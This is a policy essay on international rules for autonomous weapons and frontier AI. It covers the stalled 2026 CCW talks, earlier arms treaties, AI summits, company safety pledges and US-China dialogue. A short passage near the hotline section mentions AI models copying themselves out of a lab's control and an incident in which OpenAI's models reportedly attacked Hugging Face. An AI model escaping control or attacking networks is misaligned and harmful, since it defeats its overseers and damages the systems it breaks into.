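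The fullest account of the last two days comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the changes of wording are specific enough for delegates to dispute if they were wrong:

1. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
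2. On Friday afternoon a new text offered a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law. Nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols.
3. During the night, supporters of a treaty retreated to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument that would probably be a protocol, and then to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about 2 a.m. they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
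5. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The conference finished shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding.

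Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That is partly justified, because the new mandate is for the instrument itself, while the 2023 mandate was only for elements of one. But any party can still block the text or, if it survives, its adoption as a binding protocol.

Accounts differ in how much they blame the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report in which diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans had looked for a consensus text. Løvold says both countries got what they wanted. Both accounts can be true, because the United States opposed a treaty mandate but could leave most of the obstruction to Russia.

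#### What the consensus rule changes

A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have let the others write one and then declined to join. It presumably didn't because a protocol would have made weapons that Russia uses look illegitimate and encouraged its trading partners to treat them as illegitimate. The consensus rule therefore lets a state limit the rules that other states adopt, at least within the CCW.

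The consensus rule also helps explain why the major military powers take part. In September the American delegate praised the CCW for including "all of the key countries", and Japan, India and South Korea made similar points. Consensus has occasionally produced early bans too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) points out that the CCW prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, before their use became widespread. No major army depended on them at the time.

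The voting rule would hardly matter for a frontier AI treaty between only the United States and China, because each would have a veto anyway. But if they took the subject to a UN body that works by consensus, Russia or North Korea could block what the two countries had agreed.

### What the major states say they want

The September transcript is the best guide to national positions, because each government speaks for itself.

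| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new limits. The experts' group should remain a "forum for discussions" |
| United States | Wants several more years to work out how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| China | Favours developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate acceptable to all |
| India | Wants enough time to continue deliberations. Opposes parallel sets of rules and the "stigmatization" of new technology |
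| United Kingdom | Wants a new mandate with broad support. Did not mention a treaty |
| France | Would accept a mandate to negotiate, but would compromise to reach consensus |

China's position is less clear than Russia's. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, told the 2021 review conference that great powers in particular should show restraint in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. The Guardian reported that China was among the states at the November conference that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to have one.

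China was evidently not the main obstacle in Geneva. But it could support a protocol without giving anything up, because Russia and the United States were certain to block one, and the ministry's phrase allows China to decide later that conditions are still not mature.

Reports about France and Germany seem to contradict each other. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) says that both joined 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, and that the United Kingdom did not. Yet the Guardian later listed all three among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. France's September statement may explain this, since France favoured negotiations in it but put consensus first.

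### Can willing states go ahead without the others?

Many campaigners think the majority should now leave the CCW. Stop Killer Robots argued before the conference that getting a treaty was more important than where states negotiated it. In den Bosch had warned in March that without agreement some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. They could negotiate through the General Assembly, where a two-thirds majority can settle important questions, or hold their own conference. South Africa wants a treaty but opposes negotiating it elsewhere, because it thinks talks in several forums would deepen divisions.

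#### The landmine ban

States have taken a stalled negotiation to a new forum before. After a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that October to return to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of 1997. The final talks in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States withdrew after failing to get exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not.

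The treaty still achieved a lot. Its parties have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, though the end of several wars and better mine clearance also helped. The legal trade in these mines almost disappeared. Even the United States used hardly any in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, which suggests a treaty can influence states that refuse to join.

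Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they were leaving the treaty banning landmines. They had been willing to give up landmines while Russia kept them, until they thought Russia might invade.

#### The nuclear weapons ban

In July 2017, 122 states voted for the text of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a UN conference, and the treaty took effect in January 2021. All nine states with nuclear weapons boycotted the talks, and neither they nor any NATO member has joined. The treaty strengthens the moral case against nuclear weapons, and some investors have sold their shares in companies that make them. But it has not led the nuclear powers to give up any warheads, and several are modernising or enlarging their arsenals.

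The landmine and nuclear bans differ mainly in who held the weapons. Dozens of countries made or used landmines, and many of them joined, so the treaty removed mines even without the great powers. Almost no party to the nuclear ban had nuclear weapons to give up.

Autonomous weapons are somewhere in between. Many states can build or buy armed drones, so a treaty could change what many armies do. But a ban without Russia and Ukraine would not cover the war in which these weapons are developing fastest. Frontier AI looks much more like nuclear weapons, because the United States and China dominate it. A treaty among other countries would restrain few frontier developers.

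### The US Senate and the next president

Even if American negotiators agreed to a treaty, the Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds vote. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can reject it. The 17 least populous states have 34 senators, who together represent about 7% of Americans.

The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 and the UN disability convention in 2012. The disability convention fell five votes short, at 61 to 38, although it was modelled largely on American law. In 2022, however, senators voted 69 to 27 for the Kigali Amendment, which limits certain refrigerant gases. American chemical companies supported it because they already sold substitutes.

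A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote. In 1972 Richard Nixon submitted a temporary limit on missile launchers to both houses of Congress, where it needed only simple majorities. Presidents also make many agreements on their own authority. But a 1961 law requires a treaty or Congress's authorisation for any militarily significant limit on American forces or armaments. Lawyers would argue over whether a ceiling on commercial AI training runs counts as such a limit.

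Leaving a treaty is much easier than joining it. The Senate had approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, yet presidents withdrew from both without asking it. When senators sued Jimmy Carter in 1979 for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether he had the power. US membership in agreements made without Senate approval can change with each election. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, Donald Trump left it in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026.

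American policy on autonomous weapons has changed in the same way. Under Biden, the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023. Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promised that America would dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, and by 2026 his government was voting no. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to doubt an American promise meant to last ten years.

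China has no comparable domestic veto. The Standing Committee of its National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and it approves what the Communist Party leadership wants. Ratification is therefore quick, but no legislature or court would stop the leadership from changing its mind.

### Private companies and disputed definitions

A treaty binds governments, so each government has to pass laws that bind its companies. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but even with the chemical industry's support, Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and inspections of American chemical plants began only in 2000. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose biotechnology companies' secrets. AI companies' model weights are even more valuable secrets,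 so even a company that favours a general slowdown could lobby hard against inspections of its own data centres.

Countries have also not agreed on how to define lethal autonomous weapons. The American delegate said in September that an agreed description had "long eluded us". A broad definition could cover air defence systems that navies have used for decades, such as the American Phalanx, which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. A definition could also be so narrow that it covers almost no weapons. In a 2018 paper, China listed features that included a complete absence of human control, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, and the ability to learn beyond human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so governments could easily accept a ban on it.

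Software makes even a well-chosen definition hard to apply. If a drone needs its operator's approval for each target, a software update could remove that requirement without changing the hardware. France's delegate listed related questions that the experts had not settled, including when states must repeat their legal review of a modified system and how far a weapon may change the terms of its own mission.

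Negotiators on frontier AI would have an easier time at first because they could use a compute threshold. But the threshold would become outdated, whereas a rule that "a human must approve each attack" would mean much the same in ten years.

### Diplomacy at the speed of AI

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in Geneva that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

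| Process | Duration | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations proposed by the seven states | 12 months | 10 times |
| Landmine ban, from Axworthy's invitation to signature | 14 months | 15 times |
| EU's ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention | 20 months | 47 times |
| New CCW mandate on autonomous weapons | 24 months | 100 times |
| Landmine ban, from invitation to entry into force | 29 months | 270 times |

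Diplomats regard the landmine ban as a remarkably quick treaty. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours, so a hundredfold increase would take them to about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Over the five years that the United States reportedly wanted to work out a mandate on autonomous weapons, the same extrapolation gives a factor of about 100,000. Such extrapolations become absurd if taken far enough. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, which a drone does not need to do to find a tank. The mismatch between the pace of treaties and the pace of AI progress is therefore more serious for a treaty on frontier AI than for one on autonomous weapons, because limits on frontier AI could be obsolete before enough states had ratified them.

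#### Treaties designed to change

One common answer is a framework convention, which sets out general duties and leaves detailed limits to later protocols. This helps only if the members can agree on those protocols. Parties to the 1985 convention on the ozone layer added the Montreal Protocol two years later, but the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has the same structure, has not produced a protocol since 2003.

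The Montreal Protocol has a better rule, which lets the parties speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The vote must include majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change normally binds every party six months later, without new ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each state has to ratify, such as the Kigali Amendment. Under a similar AI treaty, the parties could quickly lower a compute ceiling, but would need an amendment to start regulating how people run finished models.

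Shipping treaties count silence as consent. Technical amendments to the main convention on safety at sea usually take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object. Under an earlier version, two-thirds of the parties had to explicitly accept each amendment, and the amendments stalled.

Technical annexes can also be slow to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its list of chemicals. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the parties agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to the list. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI can do would grow about 180-fold in that time.

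A treaty could avoid the delay by making its limits change automatically. For example, a compute ceiling could fall by a factor of three each year unless all the parties agreed to stop the reduction. A single state could then block a loosening of the ceiling but not the annual reduction. The factor of three is the pace of algorithmic progress that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, so the parties would still need a way to correct the schedule if algorithms improved faster or slower than that.

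Clauses that let a treaty's parties change its limits later are hard to reconcile with American ratification. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions the Montreal Protocol's parties had made after ratification were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress can pass a law that gives future changes domestic effect in advance, but senators who already doubted a compute ceiling would have another reason to vote against it if other governments could lower it without a new Senate vote.

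## Do non-binding commitments lead to binding ones?

A US president can endorse a declaration on AI without the Senate's approval, and a government that dislikes the text can refuse to sign without stopping the others. Declarations are therefore easy to produce, and governments have issued them regularly since 2023. Supporters of the stepwise approach hope that some will turn into legal duties, as a few did in other fields.

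### Why states choose soft law

"Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states often choose weak commitments on purpose. It grades agreements on obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how firmly the agreement legally binds a state, precision is how exactly it sets out what the state must do, and delegation is how much authority an outside body has to interpret and apply it. Hard law is strong on all three, while soft law is weak on at least one, so even a treaty can be fairly soft. For example, the Council of Europe's AI convention binds its parties but leaves most judgements to them.

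Hard law makes promises more credible, but governments bargain longer over a text they can't easily escape, and they give up some control over their own policy. Abbott and Snidal expect that loss of control to matter most in national security. Softer terms shorten the bargaining and leave governments more control. They also let states try out a rule while a problem is still poorly understood, and they make compromise easier between states that want different things. AI involves national security, great uncertainty and rivals with different aims, so the theory predicts roughly what has happened, with states making many declarations but accepting few binding obligations.

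The theory is less helpful for predicting what happens after governments adopt soft law. Abbott and Snidal accept that soft law sometimes leads to hard law, but they think it can also be the better arrangement in its own right, and a government that is content with a soft rule has no reason to harden it.

Four things can help a non-binding rule become binding. Officials may settle on definitions that treaty drafters can copy. Governments may get used to filing reports, so that a legal duty to report adds little work. Parliaments may write the rule into national law, which gives domestic companies a reason to want the same rule for their foreign competitors. Officials may also run a procedure for several years and learn whether it works. A rule will probably remain non-binding if the states that matter most stay outside it, or if the participating states can agree only on vague wording.

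Abbott and Snidal's scales also suggest a practical test for AI commitments, which is whether the text defines a duty, a trigger and a responsible office. An office inside a government falls far short of an independent international body, but if the text names no office, nobody is responsible for acting.

### A chemicals scheme that became a treaty

In the 1980s, companies were still exporting pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries with few people qualified to assess them. In 1989 two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Environment Programme, introduced a voluntary scheme called prior informed consent:

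1. A government that banned or severely restricted a chemical for health or environmental reasons reported this to the agencies.
2. The agencies sent the other participating countries a document that explained the risks.
3. An office that each country had appointed replied that the country would accept imports of the chemical, refuse them, or accept them on conditions.
4. Exporting governments passed the replies to their companies and expected them to comply.

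The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio called for a binding version of the scheme by 2000. Governments began negotiating in March 1996, finished two years later and adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998. They kept the basic procedure and carried over the 27 chemicals already on the list. The scheme had given negotiators working definitions and a network of national offices, so they could concentrate on details, such as how many countries had to restrict a chemical before it qualified.

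States also gave up little by joining the treaty. It bans no chemicals, and exporters lose sales only in countries that refuse them. The treaty is fairly shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, who ask how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. A ceiling on AI training would require the leading states to give up far more, so Rotterdam is better evidence that states could agree to a binding duty to report AI incidents than that they could agree to a binding limit on AI.

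Even this easy case took fifteen years, from the start of the voluntary scheme to the convention's entry into force in February 2004. The convention also introduced a consensus rule for adding chemicals to its list, which a few countries, usually including Russia, have used since 2006 to block chrysotile asbestos. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

### A missile code that stayed voluntary

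The Hague Code of Conduct, which Austria administers, began in November 2002 with 93 states and now has more than 140. They promise to show restraint in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction, to declare their missile policies every year, and to give notice before they launch a missile or space rocket.

The Code includes the kind of reporting that helped in Rotterdam, but it has not become a treaty in 24 years. China, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and North Korea have stayed out, and its members would be reluctant to accept binding limits while these states kept building missiles. The Code does not define "restraint", so a member can enlarge its arsenal and still claim to comply. Members have also treated the reporting as optional. The United States gave no launch notices under the Code for several years after joining, and Russia suspended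 its notices for a time.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a binding duty to notify each other at least 24 hours before any launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine, and they named the offices that would send the notices. Each feared that the other might mistake a test for an attack. Their agreement came 14 years before the non-binding Hague Code. Two rivals with a specific fear may therefore do better to negotiate a narrow duty directly than to wait for a broad code to become binding.

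### The AI summits

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023, each with its own declaration.

| Summit | Who signed | Who did not | Governments' main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia, which was not invited | To identify the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, which took part | To develop shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit |
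| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | No prominent refusals | To spread AI's benefits through voluntary projects |

The number of signatories roughly tripled while the promises on safety became weaker. At Bletchley, governments acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul, ministers set themselves a specific task and a deadline, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris for almost opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text did too little on global governance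 and national security. The United States signed in Delhi even though Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, which suggests that the declaration required little.

None of the four declarations passes the test. The Seoul ministers came closest because they had a defined task and a date, but no office was responsible for finishing the task.

#### Did companies keep their pledges?

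Leading companies agreed at Bletchley that governments should help test powerful models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. But later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

The Seoul pledge was more demanding. The signatories, 16 companies at first and four more later, promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published a framework by spring 2025. One of the 12, from Elon Musk's xAI, was only a draft, and xAI missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. The eight companies without a published framework included France's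 Mistral and all three Chinese signatories.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without full safety information. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

Competition has since weakened the promise to hold back. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to let itself relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

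The voluntary promise to publish a safety framework has become binding through domestic law, without a treaty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In the EU, a 2025 code of practice that shows developers how to meet their duties under the AI Act also calls for one. Mistral signed that code after missing the Seoul deadline. Downs and colleagues would expect this outcome, because the part of the commitments that became binding was the least burdensome for companies.

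At Delhi, companies promised to share anonymous data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Both promises are useful, but neither addresses severe risks. Anthropic and OpenAI were also already publishing studies of how people used their models.

### Official talks between the United States and China

For frontier AI, the summits matter less than agreements between the United States and China. Since 2024 the two governments have taken five public steps, and they have often described the same step differently.

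#### Geneva and Lima, 2024

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to bring government experts together. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the Chinese delegation included officials from the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. So China sent more than diplomats, but the list of agencies doesn't show how many technical specialists came.

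SecurityWeek reported that both governments called the talks constructive, but that the Americans used them to object to the misuse of AI and the Chinese used them to object to American restrictions. The Chinese government described the talks as the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue and said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides never held a second meeting, and the first produced no duty, trigger or office.

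In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published almost identical sentences. The wording comes close to defining a duty, and it is clear which decision it covers. But affirming a need is weaker than promising to meet it, and neither government named an office responsible for maintaining that control. The wording also doesn't cover AI that only advises the person in charge, such as software that falsely reports incoming missiles to a president.

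#### Beijing, May 2026

On 19 May 2026, after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing that month, a Chinese spokesperson announced that the Chinese and American presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and the reopening of China's market to more than 400 American beef plants but doesn't mention AI.

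*What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the Chinese announcement gave no time frame for starting a dialogue. At this point, only China had publicly committed to one.

China had a practical reason to want talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first suspected that claims about Anthropic's Mythos model were hype, but then began to worry that American companies would keep hacking tools like it from China while Chinese telephone and transport networks stayed exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication, but she also expects it to push ahead with AI agents.

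#### Washington, September 2026

According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams discussed AI during their trade consultations. That may explain why the Treasury leads for the United States on a subject in which it has little technical expertise.

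Trump and Xi approved the plan that week. The table compares the American wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
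| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but Chinese officials kept calling it AI. The dialogue is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

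The two governments also described the purpose differently. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The published texts commit the two sides only to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. The Straits Times reported in November that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, but EconoTimes found no mention of this in China's public summary.

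A reporter asked the Chinese government whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. Its spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel and called exchanges with the United States "an important pathway", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position on the UN two years earlier in Geneva. Trump rejects the UN route, so if the talks ever produced a draft treaty, the two governments would probably first have to agree on where to negotiate it.

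#### The missing session and the unstaffed channel

It is unclear whether the November session took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a Chinese spokesperson declined to say when the first meeting would be or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the reporter to an unnamed "competent department". By 17 November neither government had announced a date. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may count it as the promised "exchange". If so, they met the deadline without the specialists' session that a dialogue on testing would need.

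The channel is just as vague. Details on staff and follow-up are missing, and EconoTimes found no public definition of the incidents it covers. The September texts require the channel to be set up, but the duty to send a warning depends on how an incident is defined.

Experts in both countries see a danger in this. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A Chinese scholar quoted in AI Safety China, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, shares this fear and calls for mechanisms for communicating about AI incidents.

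A second channel could add to the confusion. In September the American and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If an American naval drone malfunctioned near a Chinese ship, officials would have to decide whether it was an AI incident or a military one before they knew which channel to use.

#### Shenzhen, November 2026

The only account so far of what the presidents agreed on military AI is American. In the television interview that AsiaOne reports, Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but later said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement in a drone's choice of each target. The second would allow a general to order an attack and leave the drones to choose every target.

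The Chinese account doesn't mention a military agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's own view, although it reports elsewhere that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. China's government may have agreed in private to what Bessent described, but a commitment that only one side has published is easy for the other to disown. The Lima sentence of 2024 was stronger in this respect, though it covered much less.

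| Step | Duty | Trigger | Responsible office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None | None | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Keep humans in control, stated as a shared need | A decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Hold a dialogue, in the Chinese text only | None | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | Meet once more and set up a channel | "Incidents", undefined | None named publicly |
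| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Involve humans, in the American account only | "Major" military action, undefined | None |

The steps have become more ambitious since 2024 but not much more precise. The September agreement is the most promising because it commits both governments to build something, so outsiders will eventually be able to tell whether they did.

### How the Cold War hotline acquired its triggers

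The United States and the Soviet Union also set up their hotline before they agreed when to use it. Their memorandum of June 1963 specified the cable route and the equipment, and required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The line was working ten weeks later, but neither side was required to send a warning over it in any particular situation.

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that required each government to notify the other immediately of certain events that could create a risk of nuclear war, such as an unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, or unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems. The agreement named the hotline between the two governments, which was already staffed, as the main channel for urgent messages.

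The AI channel is now ten weeks old too, and its first task is simpler than laying cable was in 1963, because each government only has to name an office and publish a contact procedure. Writing a list of events that should trigger an alert will be harder. It could begin with events that a developer would recognise, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory's control or an AI agent breaking into a network in the other country. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face would have been an event of the second kind if the victim had been Chinese. To send that alert, the American government would have had to admit, before China found out for itself, that a leading American company had lost control of its own system.

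## What scientists contributed to earlier treaties

Officials can choose a contact office by themselves, but they need specialists to tell them which events deserve an alert and which instruments would detect those events. Haas (1992) calls a network of such specialists an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise on a problem and share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy goal.

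Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermine their beliefs about causes, whereas a lobby would carry on. An epistemic community is also narrower than a profession. All seismologists share methods, but only some have worked for a ban on nuclear tests.

In Haas's account, governments turn to experts when they are uncertain, often after a crisis. The experts define the problem and explain what different policies would do, which can change what a government thinks is in its interest. They may carry ideas from one country to another, and they gain lasting influence by taking posts in ministries and international bodies. In arms control, scientists have also built the tools for checking compliance. Haas studied whether experts had influence, not whether they were right, and some influential experts were badly wrong in the early talks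 on nuclear testing.

### Nuclear testing

#### The 1958 conference and the treaty of 1963

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test killed a Japanese fisherman, and pressure grew for a ban on testing. The American and Soviet governments agreed to ask scientists whether they could detect violations. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe the experts' conference that followed in Geneva in July and August 1958. The delegates quickly agreed that instruments could detect tests in the air and the sea. Tests deep underground were harder, because only seismic waves would give them away and earthquakes produce those too. The delegates had data from just one underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the explosive power of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

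The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90% of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land-based posts, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations, and that autumn the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began a pause in testing that lasted almost three years.

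The technical agreement lasted only a few months. In January 1959 the Americans reported that new data put the network's limit nearer 20 kilotons than five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. The real number turned out to be about zero. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a country could weaken a bomb's signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Soviet delegates eventually accepted the theory but asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade one.

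Another mistake concerned the size of Soviet tests. In 1960 both governments discussed banning underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. American experts converted magnitude m into explosive yield Y, in kilotons, with a formula based on tests in Nevada:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, so m = 4.75 means about 19 kilotons

For what became the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, seismologists later found a different relation:

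m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so m = 4.75 means about 2.5 kilotons

The ban would therefore have restricted Soviet tests far more than the Americans thought. The Soviet Union had already set off a large chemical explosion in Kyrgyzstan that gave a hint of this, but Latter said he did not accept the Soviet report because it lacked confirming details.

Scientists also tried to break the deadlock unofficially. Pugwash, a series of private conferences that began in 1957, brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War. At its London meeting in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic seismometers, or "black boxes", in each country. The Soviet government took up the idea within months but would accept only three boxes, while the Americans wanted at least seven. Kennedy also asked for eight to ten inspections a year, but Khrushchev offered two or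 three.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom gave up on a full ban and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

Richards and Zavales think that pessimism about seismology did much to prevent a full ban. But they also report that Kennedy would probably have lacked the votes in the Senate even if he had settled the number of inspections. America's military chiefs supported the limited treaty only if underground testing continued. Later events also suggest that science was not the main obstacle. Seismologists discovered that shallow earthquakes produce surface waves more than six times as large as those from explosions that otherwise look the same size. By the late 1960s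 they could monitor tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, but governments kept testing.

#### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Several of his informal advisers were physicists, and they knew that a Soviet initiative would fail unless it also won support in Washington. They therefore looked for partners in American non-governmental organisations, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013). Von Hippel became one of those partners.

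On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that American scientists had installed about a dozen instruments in Kazakhstan by mid-July. The Soviet government, which had haggled over three black boxes in 1963, was now letting foreigners monitor its test site from close by.

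The project had less effect on the US government. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the planned sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American test and a demonstration of a device for measuring large explosions. In August the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for all but the smallest tests for a year. NRDC credits its project with helping to win that vote, though it had an interest in saying so. House negotiators dropped the measure in talks with the Senate, just before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

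The scientists gave Gorbachev a way to show that he would accept monitoring, and they weakened the American argument that he never would. They did not persuade him to want a test ban, since he had stopped nuclear testing nine months before the agreement with NRDC.

#### The Group of Scientific Experts

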